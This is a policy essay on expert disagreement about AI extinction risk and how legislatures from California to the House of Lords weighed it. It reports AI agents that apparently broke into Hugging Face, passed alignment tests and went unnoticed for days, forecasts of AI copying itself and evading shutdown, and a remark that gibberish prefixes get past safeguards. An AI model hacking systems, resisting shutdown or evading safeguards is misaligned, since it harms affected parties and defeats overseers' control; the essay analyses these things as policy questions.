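The participants looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 whose outcome would tell them most about the long-term risk. A good crux has to be reasonably likely as well as important, so an alarming event that has almost no chance of happening is a poor one. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't, the event is a fairly good crux for her.

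These were the strongest cruxes for each group. The last two columns give the median concerned participant's figure first and the median sceptic's second.

| Event by 2030 | Matters most to | Chance of the event | Existential risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 30%; 5% | 28%; 1% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 40%; 20% | 25%; 0.75% |
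| AI intentionally changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own | Sceptics | 2%; 0.3% | 20%; 1% |
| A developer tries to disable a system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | Sceptics | 30%; 5% | 30%; 0.2% |
| The US and China join a well-funded international body for AI safety | Sceptics | 25%; 15% | 17%; 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Concerned | 20%; 3% | 6%; 0.1% |
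| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | Concerned | 11.5%; 2% | 40%; 0.2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild | Concerned | 25%; 1% | 25%; 1% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | Concerned | 5%; 5% | 2%; 0.1% |

None of these questions has to close before 2030, and none appears to have closed early. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came closest to meeting the criteria for the METR question, but that question requires METR to find that such systems can copy themselves and survive attempts to shut them down. OpenAI's pause in some of its work on Astra doesn't meet the criteria for the power-seeking question, because the company was worried about the model's hacking ability.

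The answer to the question about the five alignment researchers looks like no so far. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, were still giving severe warnings long after 2023. The answer can be yes only if the other three, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, all halve their estimates.

Some weaker cruxes are being resolved faster. The concerned participants gave AI only a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis presumably settles that question, but neither group expected the answer to be very informative. It would have left the concerned median at 20% and the sceptical one at 0.12%. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035,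 but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The experts were closer, which is some evidence for their view of the pace of AI but little evidence about extinction.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think this reflects information more than conformity, since a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something important. If AI scientists behave similarly, a reversal by Hinton, who is concerned, or LeCun, who is sceptical, would mostly influence people who already agree with him.

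## Disagreement about the size of the risk and disagreement about the remedy

Surveys record what experts expect from AI, but those expectations don't settle what legislators should require of companies. Some people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously have opposed particular laws, and some who doubt that risk want outside auditors to inspect developers. An official who treats disagreement about the risk and disagreement about the remedy as one dispute will think scientists are more divided about policy than they are.

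### Two questions and four positions

Anthropic's position on regulation has changed since 2024. In March of that year it expected the law to eventually require outside testing, but thought it "not obvious" which standards would work, as staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recalled in July 2026. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "more serious and binding regulation". He compared powerful models to aeroplanes and said the government should block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. He also wrote that the risks had become less abstract, so his view of the danger had probably changed too.

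Narayanan and Kapoor still doubt the most alarming forecasts, but they support some mandatory rules. They stated both positions in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with people who expect superintelligence soon.

| | Favours binding rules | Opposes them or wants them to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Treats catastrophe as a serious possibility | Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who called SB 1047 "the bare minimum" (2024); Amodei, who wants "binding regulation" (2026) | Newsom, who wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but vetoed SB 1047 (2024); Anthropic, which thought the right standards "not obvious" (March 2024) |
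| Doubts it or considers it unproven | Narayanan and Kapoor, who think developers "should be required to be transparent" (2025); Lofgren, who wanted governance to guard against "demonstrable risks" (2024) | LeCun, who calls an AI takeover science fiction and signed the letter against SB 1047; Trump, who has no concerns about extinction and chose a voluntary accord (2026) |

None of the prominent scientists who fear that AI may cause human extinction seems to reject binding rules, although someone could consistently do both, perhaps for fear of losing to less careful countries. Governor Gavin Newsom and Anthropic are not clear examples of this combination either. Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill but signed another, SB 53, a year later, and Anthropic mainly wanted to develop the standards first.

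The column a person belongs in also depends on the rule in question. Lofgren belongs in the left column for whistleblower protection and in the right column for SB 1047. Li is not in the table because she opposed SB 1047 without saying how large she thought the danger was.

### Two California bills

If the dispute over SB 1047 was mainly about the remedy, some of that bill's opponents should have supported a milder one. Twenty-one academics and policy specialists wrote to California's lawmakers in April 2025 in support of such a bill, SB 813, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom (2025), the non-profit that sponsored the bill, published their letter. Under SB 813, the attorney general would approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify AI systems. Developers could choose to take part in return for some legal protection.

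Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig, who had campaigned together for SB 1047, all signed. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reported that other signatories had opposed SB 1047 or stayed out of the debate, but the only former opponent it named was Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. No one who signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, including LeCun and Stoica, is among the 21, though Fathom may never have asked them. Still, the 21 signatures are much better evidence that supporters of strong rules will accept weak rules than that opponents will support them.

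The bill's supporters also wanted it for different reasons. The signatories wrote that many of them thought "more has to be done", which makes SB 813 a first step. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presents it as a possible alternative to "heavy-handed regulation". People who support a voluntary law for these two reasons will disagree again as soon as someone proposes a compulsory one.

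The system was voluntary only for developers, although the signatories called it "entirely voluntary". As first written, SB 813 would have stopped injured people from suing over a certified AI system unless the harm was intentional. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software and uses it anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The staff thought SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard of safety, while SB 813 would in effect have set a maximum, since a certified developer would have little reason to do more than certification required.

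Business groups and consumer advocates opposed the first version of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce thought its terms were vague and worried that the certifying bodies would exclude industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the legal shield. Fathom had an interest in the bill because it hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

McNerney weakened the shield and later removed it. By July 2026 a court could consider an audit as evidence but didn't have to accept it as proof of care. The consumer groups were no longer listed as opponents, but TechNet, a technology trade association, still was, arguing that California's standards might conflict with those of other states. Its opposition to even a voluntary scheme suggests that some of the resistance to AI bills has little to do with extinction risk or compulsion.

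The final version of SB 813 passed the Assembly 67–6 and the Senate 39–0 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which remains voluntary and takes effect on 1 January (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The milder remedy probably helped SB 813 win more votes, but the two bills were voted on two years apart, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before the vote on SB 813.

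### What experts want companies to do

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about remedies and reported the results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They invited 92 people from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build AGI should do, such as report safety incidents, and on average they agreed with every one. Of the respondents, 98% at least somewhat agreed that laboratories should have outsiders audit their models, assess risks before release and test for dangerous capabilities.

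Such high agreement, 98%, is rare on questions about AI, but it came from a small group of invited experts who may have been unusually interested in safety. They were also judging what laboratories should do, not whether a law should require it. LeCun could agree that a careful company tests its models and still oppose a law requiring the tests.

Some developers now accept legal requirements too. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly committee's staff, California's legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits but had enacted none by July 2026, mainly for lack of rules about who may audit AI and what standards an auditor must apply. Trade associations had called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". SB 813 could help build that profession, although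 it does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

### A joint text by opponents

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, with others, published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. That same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay comparing AI with electricity and the internet. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought these five together after a workshop that July, where participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near term for two days and found none.

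The two sides' long-term forecasts are far apart. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. But both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that nothing would be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

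They also agreed on several policies:

- Governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during and after training.
- The law should protect whistleblowers better and give outside safety researchers legal protection.
- Governments should hire people who can evaluate models and follow the industry.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
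- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

These policies don't require either side's forecasts to be right, and one forecast that both sides share already looks doubtful. All five thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Riemann proof came a year after they published this, although a mathematician guided the work. Disclosure and audits would be at least as useful after such a surprise as before it.

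*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had earlier discussed why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The five didn't find one, since neither side moved its forecasts towards the other's. They looked instead for measures that both sides could support for their own reasons, which is much easier. A minister could do the same without first deciding which side to believe.

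The two sides disagree again about strong AGI. Both think alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, is unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They would therefore see an audit that finds a superhuman system misaligned as a reason to stop.

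### Why similar views of AI lead to different remedies

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and drew a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisational change.

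Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and his two co-authors place some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same quadrant as these executives, because the critics also focus on how fast AI is improving, though they want to slow it down. People in the opposite quadrant treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three co-authors put themselves in a quadrant with people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they think it has too few people in it.

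Their chart leaves out the probability of catastrophe and the choice between binding and voluntary rules, but it helps explain why two people who both consider AI powerful can want different remedies. Someone who thinks a superintelligent system would overcome every obstacle has to act before anyone builds it, while someone who expects the obstacles to hold can work on strengthening them. Kapoor and his co-authors call this second approach resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would limit what a government could achieve by licensing a few companies.

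This approach relies on obstacles that might fail when they are most needed. For example, a hospital's slow procurement rules wouldn't restrain an AI agent that broke into its computers. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to test whether AI can conduct open-ended research, because success would challenge their view. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

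### Company heads agreed, but Congress didn't

On 12 September 2026, the heads of rival laboratories agreed about the danger more closely than would have seemed likely a year earlier. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay that morning arguing that companies needed to pace the development of frontier models. He warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and by evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the essay's direction.

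Two days later, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found that Congress did not agree on what to do. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted a "partnership" with AI companies. Members of both parties on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating a bill, and OpenAI was its strongest supporter. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. Altman and Amodei agreed that development should slow down but disagreed about the main bill under discussion.

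Other proposals ranged widely. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A draft bill released in June by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have required audits of large developers twice a year. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety's political arm wrote to the Senate on 16 September to call for mandatory government standards and oppose replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

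David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that slowing down would let China catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was "another bid for regulatory capture". Altman had already said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation to work on safety (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)).

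Congress could hardly have passed a law within days, but it still had not acted by October. The episode is an imperfect test of what legislators would do if the scientists agreed, since LeCun and Ng remained unconvinced and company heads have interests that scientists may not share. Even so, much of the argument in Washington was about China, who should write the standards, and whether states could go further, and those questions would remain even if LeCun changed his mind.

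### Where the size of the risk matters again

Whether two camps can both support a measure depends on its cost and how much of the risk it removes. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A measure that costs c and removes a share r of the risk is worth adopting when the probability of catastrophe is above c/(1,000r). The costs and effects below are invented, but the camps' probability estimates, 0.12% and 20%, come from the structured debate.

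| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth adopting above | Sceptics (0.12%) | Worried camp (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% | Adopt | Adopt |
| Outside audits | 1 | 10% | 1% | Reject | Adopt |
| Long pause | 50 | 50% | 10% | Reject | Adopt |

Narayanan and Kapoor support audits anyway, which makes sense if audits also help with ordinary problems such as security flaws. If those benefits are worth 0.9 units, the net cost of an audit falls to 0.1, and the audit is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%, which even the sceptics accept it is. A pause has fewer such benefits and delays whatever good the new models would do. Its value therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the risk, and an official who gives both camps equal weight would be close to undecided about it.

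Licensing falls between audits and a pause. Everyone might agree that an inspector should examine a model, but licensing also requires someone to decide when to refuse permission. A regulator who agreed with LeCun would rarely refuse over loss of control, while one who agreed with Hinton might refuse often. Even SB 1047, the stricter of the two California bills, did not require licences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that keeping control of AI doesn't require drastic policy interventions.

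People who agree that the danger is large still disagree about pauses. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, whereas Sanders would ban the most advanced systems. ABC News reported that Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, that testing models before release would be harder, and that a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

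The two sides could extend their agreement by choosing a trigger, a result that would lead both to support a speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. They and the *AI 2027* group have said they are working on measurements that would show which future is approaching, but they haven't yet named a result that would serve as the trigger.

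## How legislators weighed conflicting testimony

The five researchers argued for two days before writing down what they agreed on. A legislator usually hears several witnesses in an hour or so, can't follow the technical details, and must later vote. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and described five kinds of evidence that might help.

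| Evidence | What a legislator can do | Difficulty with Hinton and LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Watch them answer each other and notice which objections go unanswered | A fluent speaker can seem right and be wrong |
| Agreement by other experts | Ask how many hold each view and how they came to it | The field is divided |
| Appraisals of the experts | Look at their prizes, posts and qualifications | They share the same Turing Award |
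| Interests and biases | Ask who pays them and what they stand to gain | Both camps have financial backers |
| Track record | Check their earlier predictions | Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction |

Suppose scientist X tells a senator that AI is dangerous and scientist Y agrees. According to Goldman, Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X is right and 40% when X is wrong, Y's agreement should double the senator's odds that X is right. If Y is a disciple who would agree either way, the odds shouldn't change. A letter from 400 scientists could therefore deserve as much weight as hundreds of independent opinions, or as little as a few.

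In Goldman's example of a track record, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether a predicted eclipse happened. AI scientists have also made predictions that a layperson can check. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, but hospitals still train them. LeCun's claim that language models can't spend longer on harder problems no longer holds either. Hinton overestimated what AI could do and LeCun underestimated it, so a legislator can learn little from their records about who is right about extinction.

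### The Senate forum of December 2023

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI in 2023. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Schumer's office, lists 15 witnesses. Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon represented the worried side. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The sceptics included Ng, Omaar and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a witness, as did Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects.

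This was a good group for testing the disagreement, because a senator could have asked Ng, whose estimate was one in 10 million, and Bengio to find the weakest step in each other's argument. The public can't tell whether anyone did. Fortune (2023) reported that the first forum in the series took place behind closed doors, and what is known of the discussion at the eighth comes from attendees.

Senators told reporters that the witnesses were clearly divided, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Some were convinced that AI smarter than people was an existential threat, while others doubted that anyone would build it soon. These positions are compatible, since such AI could be both dangerous and many years away. Senator Todd Young, a Republican who helped organise the forums, objected to sorting risks into "doomsday level" and everything else. He wanted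 a vocabulary and a method for measuring the levels in between, which would have helped senators find out whether the witnesses disagreed about the danger or the timing.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, instead listed four points that "we can all agree on":

- AI has great potential but also poses immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, but only if the leading companies become more open.
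- The government must create and enforce guardrails against both short-term and long-term risks.
- Research on alignment is "key to decreasing existential risk", and the federal government should help make it happen quickly.

Everyone probably didn't agree on all four points. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10 million has little reason to think that reducing it is urgent. Casado was still arguing the following year that new rules should wait. The point about open source fits the views of Casado and Ng better than those of Bengio, who had told the same forum that regulators should decide whether companies could release powerful models openly. Schumer's list gave each camp something it wanted, but a senator who read only the list wouldn't have learned that the witnesses disagreed.

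Schumer treated the disagreement as a reason to hedge, calling for both guardrails and research. He planned for Senate committees to start writing bills in early 2024. Nearly three years later, Congress still hadn't passed guardrails on AI development, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). For AI companies, the result was the same as if senators had taken the disagreement as a reason to do nothing. This doesn't show that the disagreement caused the inaction, since bills can fail in the Senate for many other reasons.

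### The House of Lords inquiry

The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, did more of its questioning in public. In 2023 it set out to examine what large language models would do over the next three years. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised the committee, and transcripts of the hearings are available through UK Parliament's *Large language models*.

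The members heard Stuart Russell and Phil Blunsom, the chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, answer the same question about existential risk in one session. Blunsom did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell also thought that language models were "not on the direct path" to superintelligence. He said they lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, which they would probably need to overcome human resistance. LeCun makes much the same point. But Russell couldn't say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to give the models this ability.

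The committee concluded that existential risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years. This was a sound use of the evidence, because Russell and Blunsom independently supported that conclusion. However, the committee's remit made agreement easier, since Blunsom's reassurance covered only language models and Russell worried mainly about whatever came after them.

The committee also thought it "highly likely" that existential risks wouldn't materialise within a decade, but its evidence for this was weaker. It cited surveys of people in the industry, some of which gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that current abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. The researchers were describing current AI, so their view is little evidence of what AI could do by 2034.

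British intelligence analysts use a standard scale for such phrases, on which "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%. If the peers meant it that way, they were allowing a 10% to 20% chance that the danger would arise within ten years, as high as Hinton's usual estimate. But they also called the chance "remote", which means 5% or less on the same scale, so they probably weren't using the terms that strictly. A minister could still have quoted either phrase as the committee's view.

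In its summary, the committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and hoped they would decline, though in the risk chapter it found "no consensus" about the long-term likelihood. Its seven paragraphs on existential risk don't quote Hinton, who appears only in a footnote, as the unnamed "AI pioneer" of a Reuters headline. The committee did cite a lawyer and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, for the view that talk of existential risk distracts from more immediate dangers. It had warned at the start of the chapter that some organisations may gain from emphasising or playing down risk, but it didn't repeat the warning when it cited the investor.

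The committee relied more on Russell when assessing catastrophic risk, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK or tens of billions of pounds in damage. He told members that nuclear operators must show how likely a sudden disaster is, and that AI developers can't do this. He also said that people could get past a model's safeguards by putting gibberish in front of a harmful question. Peers could have checked this claim themselves, which may be why it was persuasive. The committee adopted Russell's conclusion that developers should build safe systems from the start instead of adding guardrails afterwards.

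Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told committee members that there were well-understood warning signs for pandemics but none for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish such signs as an immediate priority. It also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models because relying on companies' voluntary promises "would be naïve".

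The committee thought the extinction warnings were overblown but still hedged against them, and the warning signs could have served as triggers for stricter rules. A legislature can therefore want the kind of tests Hinton supports without believing him.

The peers' own judgments can now be checked against events. The three years they considered end in February 2027, and so far AI hasn't killed a thousand people in Britain. But they also described agents that would move around the internet semi-autonomously and carry out sophisticated hacks. They noted that such agents didn't exist yet, but declined to rule out a sudden leap. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did roughly what the peers had described.

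A parliamentary committee can only make recommendations. When the whole House of Lords debated the subject in November 2024, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was still asking the minister to confine any new tests to "the largest and riskiest models". She also warned against letting fear dominate the conversation (House of Lords, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after it finished the inquiry, replied that AI could pose an extinction risk, "as recognised by world leaders, AI scientists and leading AI company CEOs". By Goldman's reasoning, the world leaders' agreement adds very little evidence, since they presumably got the idea from the scientists.

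Lord Knight also thought that most peers left technology to "a small group of usual suspects". If he is right, about a dozen people had to choose between Russell and Blunsom, and the other members had to decide whether to trust them.

### Canada's AI bill

Canada's House of Commons was considering the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government had introduced in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. Bengio told the Commons industry committee in February 2024 that Parliament should pass it quickly, even if it was imperfect. Many of the critics who wanted to remove the AI provisions objected to vague drafting and poor consultation, so MPs mostly heard disagreement about how to regulate AI.

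The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament after announcing that he would resign. The outcome doesn't fit any of the three interpretations, because a political crisis decided it. The bill's failure therefore doesn't show that MPs disbelieved Bengio's testimony.

### Congress after Coxon's resignation

American legislators reacted unusually quickly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that within days, Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington "needs to wake up" and Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI.

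Coxon had won no prizes comparable to Hinton's and said little that Hinton hadn't been saying for years. The Hugging Face hack two months earlier and the 150 million views of Coxon's post probably contributed more to his influence than his decision to give up a job to speak out. Leaving the job may have given legislators less reason to suspect his motives, but Hinton had also left his employer, in 2023, without the same effect.

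Several Republican senators suspected the industry's motives. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that many of the companies' appeals looked like "rent-seeking", an attempt to use regulation to lock out competitors. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation wanted protection from competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own future security products.

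The senators were reasonable to ask about witnesses' interests, and they are right that a large company can gain from rules that burden small ones. But they raised the question about company heads, and it is no reason to discount Hinton, Bengio or Coxon, who had no such market to protect. The same question applies to investors who oppose regulation. If a witness has a motive to exaggerate, a legislator should give the testimony less weight, but the motive isn't evidence that the danger is small.

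Scott also objected that people with families shouldn't build something that would kill them. This argument about conduct is a fair one to put to executives who say they fear extinction. They usually answer that someone more careless would build it if they stopped. Scott could have tested that answer by asking what they would do if everyone had to stop.

Reuters reported that Cruz had also pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks" in a television interview earlier that month. He may see no conflict with his later remarks, since he can distrust the companies and still want some rules.

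The two most powerful Republicans spent less time on the evidence. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the warnings overstated and said a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In that account, neither cited LeCun, Ng or any other scientist. Officials who treat the disagreement as a reason not to act at least admit that it exists, whereas "hoax" implies that the worried scientists are lying. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator about to retire, rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to take the lead.

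### A kill switch or a study

On 16 September two Republican senators had an argument that closely matches two of the three readings. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill would have required companies that sell advanced models to be able to shut them down. Kennedy said that self-improving AI might, in the worst case, escape human control, and that he wanted to balance innovation with public safety. He was hedging against the worst case, because a shutdown button would do little harm if it never came.

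Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because he thought another study would only cause delay.

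Paul's position is consistent with uncertainty, and his example raised a real question about which systems the bill covered. He told reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor. But the reports mention no deadline for his study and no finding that would have led him to support a mandate. Kennedy could have agreed to the committee if his bill got a vote by a fixed date, which would have shown whether Paul wanted information or delay. Neither the study nor the switch mandate went ahead. Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything.

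Hinton's evidence wouldn't have settled the argument. He told CNN that week that a kill switch won't work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). A senator who believed all his warnings could therefore have voted against Kennedy's bill as useless, or for it as a temporary measure.

### The private Senate briefing

Hinton was in the Capitol on the day of Kennedy's attempt. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing, which Curi (2026) revealed a week earlier in *Scoop*. The speakers were Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face hack. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders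 convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, confirms that Hinton attended.

The briefing had a bipartisan audience, but none of the three speakers was a sceptic, so senators couldn't watch anyone answer LeCun's objections or give a different explanation of the hack. Leaving out the companies removed one source of bias, but it also excluded the people who knew most about what had happened. Cotra was probably the most useful witness by Goldman's standards, because she could describe an event that other investigators had also examined, and senators didn't have to take her view of the future on trust.

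After the briefing, Tegmark said that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He wants an AI equivalent of the agency that approves new drugs. He spoke at the briefing and is a campaigner, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well it went.

A week later Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had mentioned his plans for such a ban before the briefing, so Hinton and the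 others can't have given him the idea that day. He was probably using the briefing to persuade his colleagues.

Sanders's bill doesn't match any of the three readings, because all of them start from the disagreement among scientists and he had already chosen a side. Trump had already chosen the opposite side. A permanent ban is also harder to justify as a hedge than the prohibition Hinton and Bengio backed in 2025, which would end if scientists came to agree that superintelligence was safe.

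Other members proposed measures that would produce evidence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess dangers including loss of control. Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this informally and wanted to make sure it continued. Someone who agrees with LeCun could support such a programme, hoping it would prove him right. But Gold and Wu had found at the start of that week that Congress couldn't agree on any bill.

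### The New York City Council

On 5 October the New York City Council heard from both the industry and its critics in public. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that all 51 members were invited to sit together as one committee for the first time since 2022. Coxon testified voluntarily. The council took the rare step of subpoenaing Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives.

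Coxon said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Kokotajlo's claims were easier to check. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had earned reasonable scores on alignment tests, and that the company took days to notice what they were doing. If so, a good test score is weak evidence that a model is safe, and a council member can understand why without knowing how neural networks learn.

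Julie Menin, the council's speaker, pressed the companies harder than senators seem to have pressed anyone. She asked each representative to put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was "remotely acceptable". Izaguirre reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

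Dwyer's answer makes some sense as a rule for a company, which could refuse to train a model at any of those levels of risk. It helps a legislator less, because the right policy can depend on how high the risk is. In the earlier example, a 5% risk would justify outside audits but not a long pause. Dwyer also said companies shouldn't train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin might have learned more by asking what that case was for OpenAI's latest model, and whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

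All the witnesses Izaguirre and Gioino name were current or former employees of AI companies. The council therefore heard a dispute about whether companies were careful enough, not the one between Hinton and LeCun. A sceptic with no stake in the industry could have challenged both Turner's one-in-three figure and the companies' assurances.

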